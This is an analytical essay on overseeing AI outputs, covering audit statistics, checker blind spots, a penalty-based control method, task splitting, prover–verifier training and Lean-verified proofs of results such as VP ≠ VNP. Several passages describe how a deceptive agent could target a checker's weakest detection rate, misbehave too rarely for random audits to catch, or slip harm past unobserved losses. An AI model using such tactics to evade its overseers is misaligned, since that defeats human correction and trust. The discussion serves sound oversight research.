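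Audits of difficult work are slow. Mathematicians took more than 500 hours to grade 200 olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues. At that pace, auditing 30,000 answers would take one person 75,000 hours, or about 37 years of work. A limit on the error rate ten times lower would require ten times as many audits.

A model that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance that experts find no errors in 30,000 audits is only 22%. If they find one error, they need to audit about 47,000 answers in total, with no other errors, to support the same claim. If they recognise only half the errors that the normal checks missed, they need 60,000 clean audits instead of 30,000, and if they recognise none of them, no sample is large enough.

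Auditing whole jobs doesn't reduce the work. If experts audit 59 complete jobs and find no undetected errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such jobs contain one. At 1,000 steps per job, that means auditing 59,000 steps.

### Systematic and deliberate errors

Detection rates and audit results both depend on the mix of errors in the sample. A checker that catches 99% of nine kinds of error and 9% of a tenth has an average detection rate of 90% if all ten kinds are equally common. If a change in tax law then causes a model to make the tenth kind of error in every tax return, the checker will catch only 9% of that season's errors.

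An agent that knew the checker's weakness and was trying to get harmful code past it would choose the tenth kind every time. The relevant figure would then be the checker's lowest detection rate, not its average. Training against a checker can steer a model towards the same weakness even if the model has no intention to deceive. Random audits also give little protection against an agent that misbehaves on only one input in a million, since it would have a 97% chance of passing an audit of 30,000 answers.

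However, the more often a deliberate attacker tries, the more likely it is to be caught. If each attempt has a 9% chance of discovery, the chance that 25 attempts all go undetected is below 10%, and a single discovery would give the developer a reason to re-examine everything else. This offers little protection if one success could do lasting damage. Monitoring an agent while it works can reveal problems that its finished output hides, but monitors have weaknesses too.

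Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that doesn't assume future errors will resemble past ones. A strong agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. Weaker overseers also score them, and each action loses points according to how far the overseers' scores differ from the ones they give a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A number λ sets the weight of this penalty. After each action, the system changes λ to

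λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss runs from 0 for a safe outcome to 1 for a bad one, α is the average loss that the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 1%, one bad outcome tightens the controls as much as 99 safe ones loosen them.

Adding up these changes over T actions gives an average loss of α plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. A high enough λ makes the agent choose the default every time, so if the default is safe, λ can't keep growing and the average loss settles at or below α. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In a test on coding tasks, weak overseers constrained a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm.

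The guarantee depends on observing the losses. If the system notices only half the bad outcomes, keeping the observed rate at 1% allows a true rate of 2%. Worse, the system counts a harmful action that nobody notices as safe and loosens its controls. The method suits failures that are visible and tolerable in small numbers, which leaves out many of the errors that most worry AI safety researchers.

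### Splitting tasks and training for legibility

Overseers can also change the work so that checking it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Overman and Bayati mention two related proposals, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, that split a hard evaluation into simpler questions that people can supervise.

Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors in a long engineering report. With AI help, she splits it into 20 questions, such as whether a certain beam can carry a certain load, and catches 95% of the errors they cover. But a fifth of the errors come from how she split the report, such as a load that no question mentions, and she catches none of those. Her overall detection rate rises from 50% to 76%. Even perfect answers to all 20 questions wouldn't raise it above 80%.

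Splitting also struggles with obfuscated arguments, which reach a false conclusion through many plausible steps. Even someone who knows the conclusion is false may be unable to find the faulty step. Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when debates that repeatedly divide a question can withstand such arguments. They also cite more encouraging work in mathematics by Lightman and colleagues, who found that supervising each step of a model's reasoning can produce better results than supervising only its final answer.

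Another approach is to train models to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues developed one such method, the prover–verifier game, in 2024. A strong model, the prover, earns a reward when a small verifier accepts its solution, which must be correct when the prover plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. Developers then train the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it learns to reject wrong solutions like those it used to accept and the helpful prover has to make its reasoning easy to confirm.

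Prover-verifier training differs from rewarding whatever a judge likes, because the developers know the right answers during training and reward the sneaky prover for persuasive wrong answers only to expose the verifier's weaknesses. It also differs from calibration rewards, which change the confidence a model states but not its reasoning. However, the method requires problems with known answers, and the verifier learns only about tricks that the sneaky prover discovers. An answer that a small model can check also may not be easy for a person to check.

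Legibility can be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose that training a model for legibility raises its error rate from 2% to 3% but also raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 80%. The rate of undetected errors then falls from 1% to 0.6%, so the less accurate model is safer, but only if reviewers check its output.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a program can check that every step of a proof follows from the rules, if a person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Unless the checker has a bug, it rejects every invalid step, whether obvious or subtle, accidental or deliberate. The lowest detection rate for invalid steps is therefore the same as the average.

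In autumn 2026, AI companies released Lean proofs for several famous problems. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about two similar quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the determinant of an n × n table can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a polynomial in n. Anthropic's model proved that the permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0. Any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), so this bound eventually exceeds every polynomial.

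According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's proof takes about 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's about 440,000. Lean checks that the steps are valid, so nobody has to read those lines for that purpose, but someone still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses to know what the proof establishes.

Errors in the definitions can be easy to miss. In VP ≠ VNP, a calculation may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If a formal definition didn't allow reuse, Lean could accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem, because calculations without reuse are more limited. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this kind of mismatch a more serious concern than bugs in Lean.

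The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October shows how much of this work people still have to do. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet a list of conditions that each involve three switches. The hypothesis was that, for some c > 0, every method of solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn). Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic found faster algorithms.

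OpenAI's paper gives a running time of 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), while its Lean proof establishes the slightly slower 2^(O(n(log log n)²/√log n)), according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Both exponents eventually fall below cn for every positive c, so either result refutes the hypothesis, but someone had to compare the two statements to establish that the difference was harmless.

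Anthropic warns in the notes to its proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and it kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it. It also had AI models compare the Lean proof with the paper. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so adding a human reader helps more here than adding another copy. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' formal statements by hand.

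Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, noticed that the step between the two was informal, and in November he reported checks that close the gap. Fortnow describes a similar difficulty in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). One well-known proof relies on the fact that a simple combination of fast calculations is also fast. He found this too obvious to mention when he presented the proof in 2025, but it is very complicated to state and prove in Lean. AI models are rapidly taking over this work. Fortnow added to his post that OpenAI had since released a Lean proof of a result he had used as an example of the problem.

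Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that when an AI model translates a proof into Lean, a successful check doesn't guarantee that the ordinary-language version is correct. That is true, but if the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem holds even if the ordinary-language version contains a mistake. The risk is to people who rely on that version to understand or extend the argument.

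How hard it is to check a statement depends on the subject. Anthropic reports that Claude recently wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anyone who knows school algebra can understand the theorem's claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Most practical requirements are much harder to write down. A developer might want a proof that the function CriticGPT examined never opens files outside "/safedir". If she defined "inside" as having a path that begins with those characters, the faulty function would pass, because the specification would contain the same mistake as the code.

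### The burden of understanding

People may be unable to explain a proof even when it is valid and proves the right theorem. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, he published a four-page summary. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that he withheld the 250,000-page written draft because he thought it was unfit for mathematicians to read. The Lean proof has 17 million lines. *ProofVMM*, a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites an outside audit that reran the check and examined the theorem's statement.

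Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't convinced himself that they are true. People already depend on authority for most of what they know, and Lean is a better authority than most. But an overseer usually needs to do more than know that a result is correct. She may have to decide whether it answers the question she cares about, or what to do next.

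STOC's rules for 2027 are meant to shift part of this burden to authors. The organisers explain that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Each author may submit at most five papers, and the organisers publish all submissions with the authors' names. The last two conferences received about 800 submissions each, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers on average even if every paper had only one reader.

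STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require each submission to include a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, and they may use language models to help check the paper. The video complements a correctness check but can't replace one, because it tests whether an author understands the result, and a fluent speaker could give a good talk about a false theorem.

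Universities face the same problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends guidelines from a group of theory professors, who would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. Both policies limit quantity so that people have time to examine each piece of work, which in effect sets a minimum budget per action.

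People's understanding of a result can catch up after it is proved. Within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another. AI can also help make proofs easier to understand. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite one of OpenAI's less readable proofs, and Gasarch considers the result better written. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), dynomight argues that if understanding is part of the job, research can't go faster than people can understand it, but expects that it could still go much faster than now.

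### The case for optimism and the case for pessimism

Optimists can point out that if error rates keep falling, the undetected error rate must eventually fall too, however poor the checkers are. Thorough checking should also become easier, because a developer can have a model spend hours checking each answer when a person could spare only six minutes. In mathematics, machine checking already meets a higher standard than human review. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proof checker Lean certifies the VP ≠ VNP proofs well beyond the level journals normally require. As AI gets better at formal work, more software and engineering could meet that standard, and people would need to read only the specifications.

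Pessimists can accept all of this and still expect harm to grow. The undetected error rate is only one factor in the formula, and people tend to use a model more often, for more important work and with less review, when its error rate falls. The remaining errors will tend to be those that people and other models overlook, so extra checking may find few of them. Evidence of safety also becomes harder to gather as the required standard rises. Some of the most important judgements, such as whether a new model is safe to deploy, have no formal statement that Lean could check. If a model deliberately deceives its developers, they will learn little from its good average record about the cases in which it chooses to do so.

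The optimists have the better argument when errors are accidental, failures soon become visible and no single failure is ruinous, because users can measure the harm and use the model less if it grows. The pessimists' argument is stronger when a great deal depends on one judgement that nobody can test in advance. A falling error rate on other tasks is weak evidence about that judgement, and the audits that could provide better evidence need experts who can recognise the right answer.
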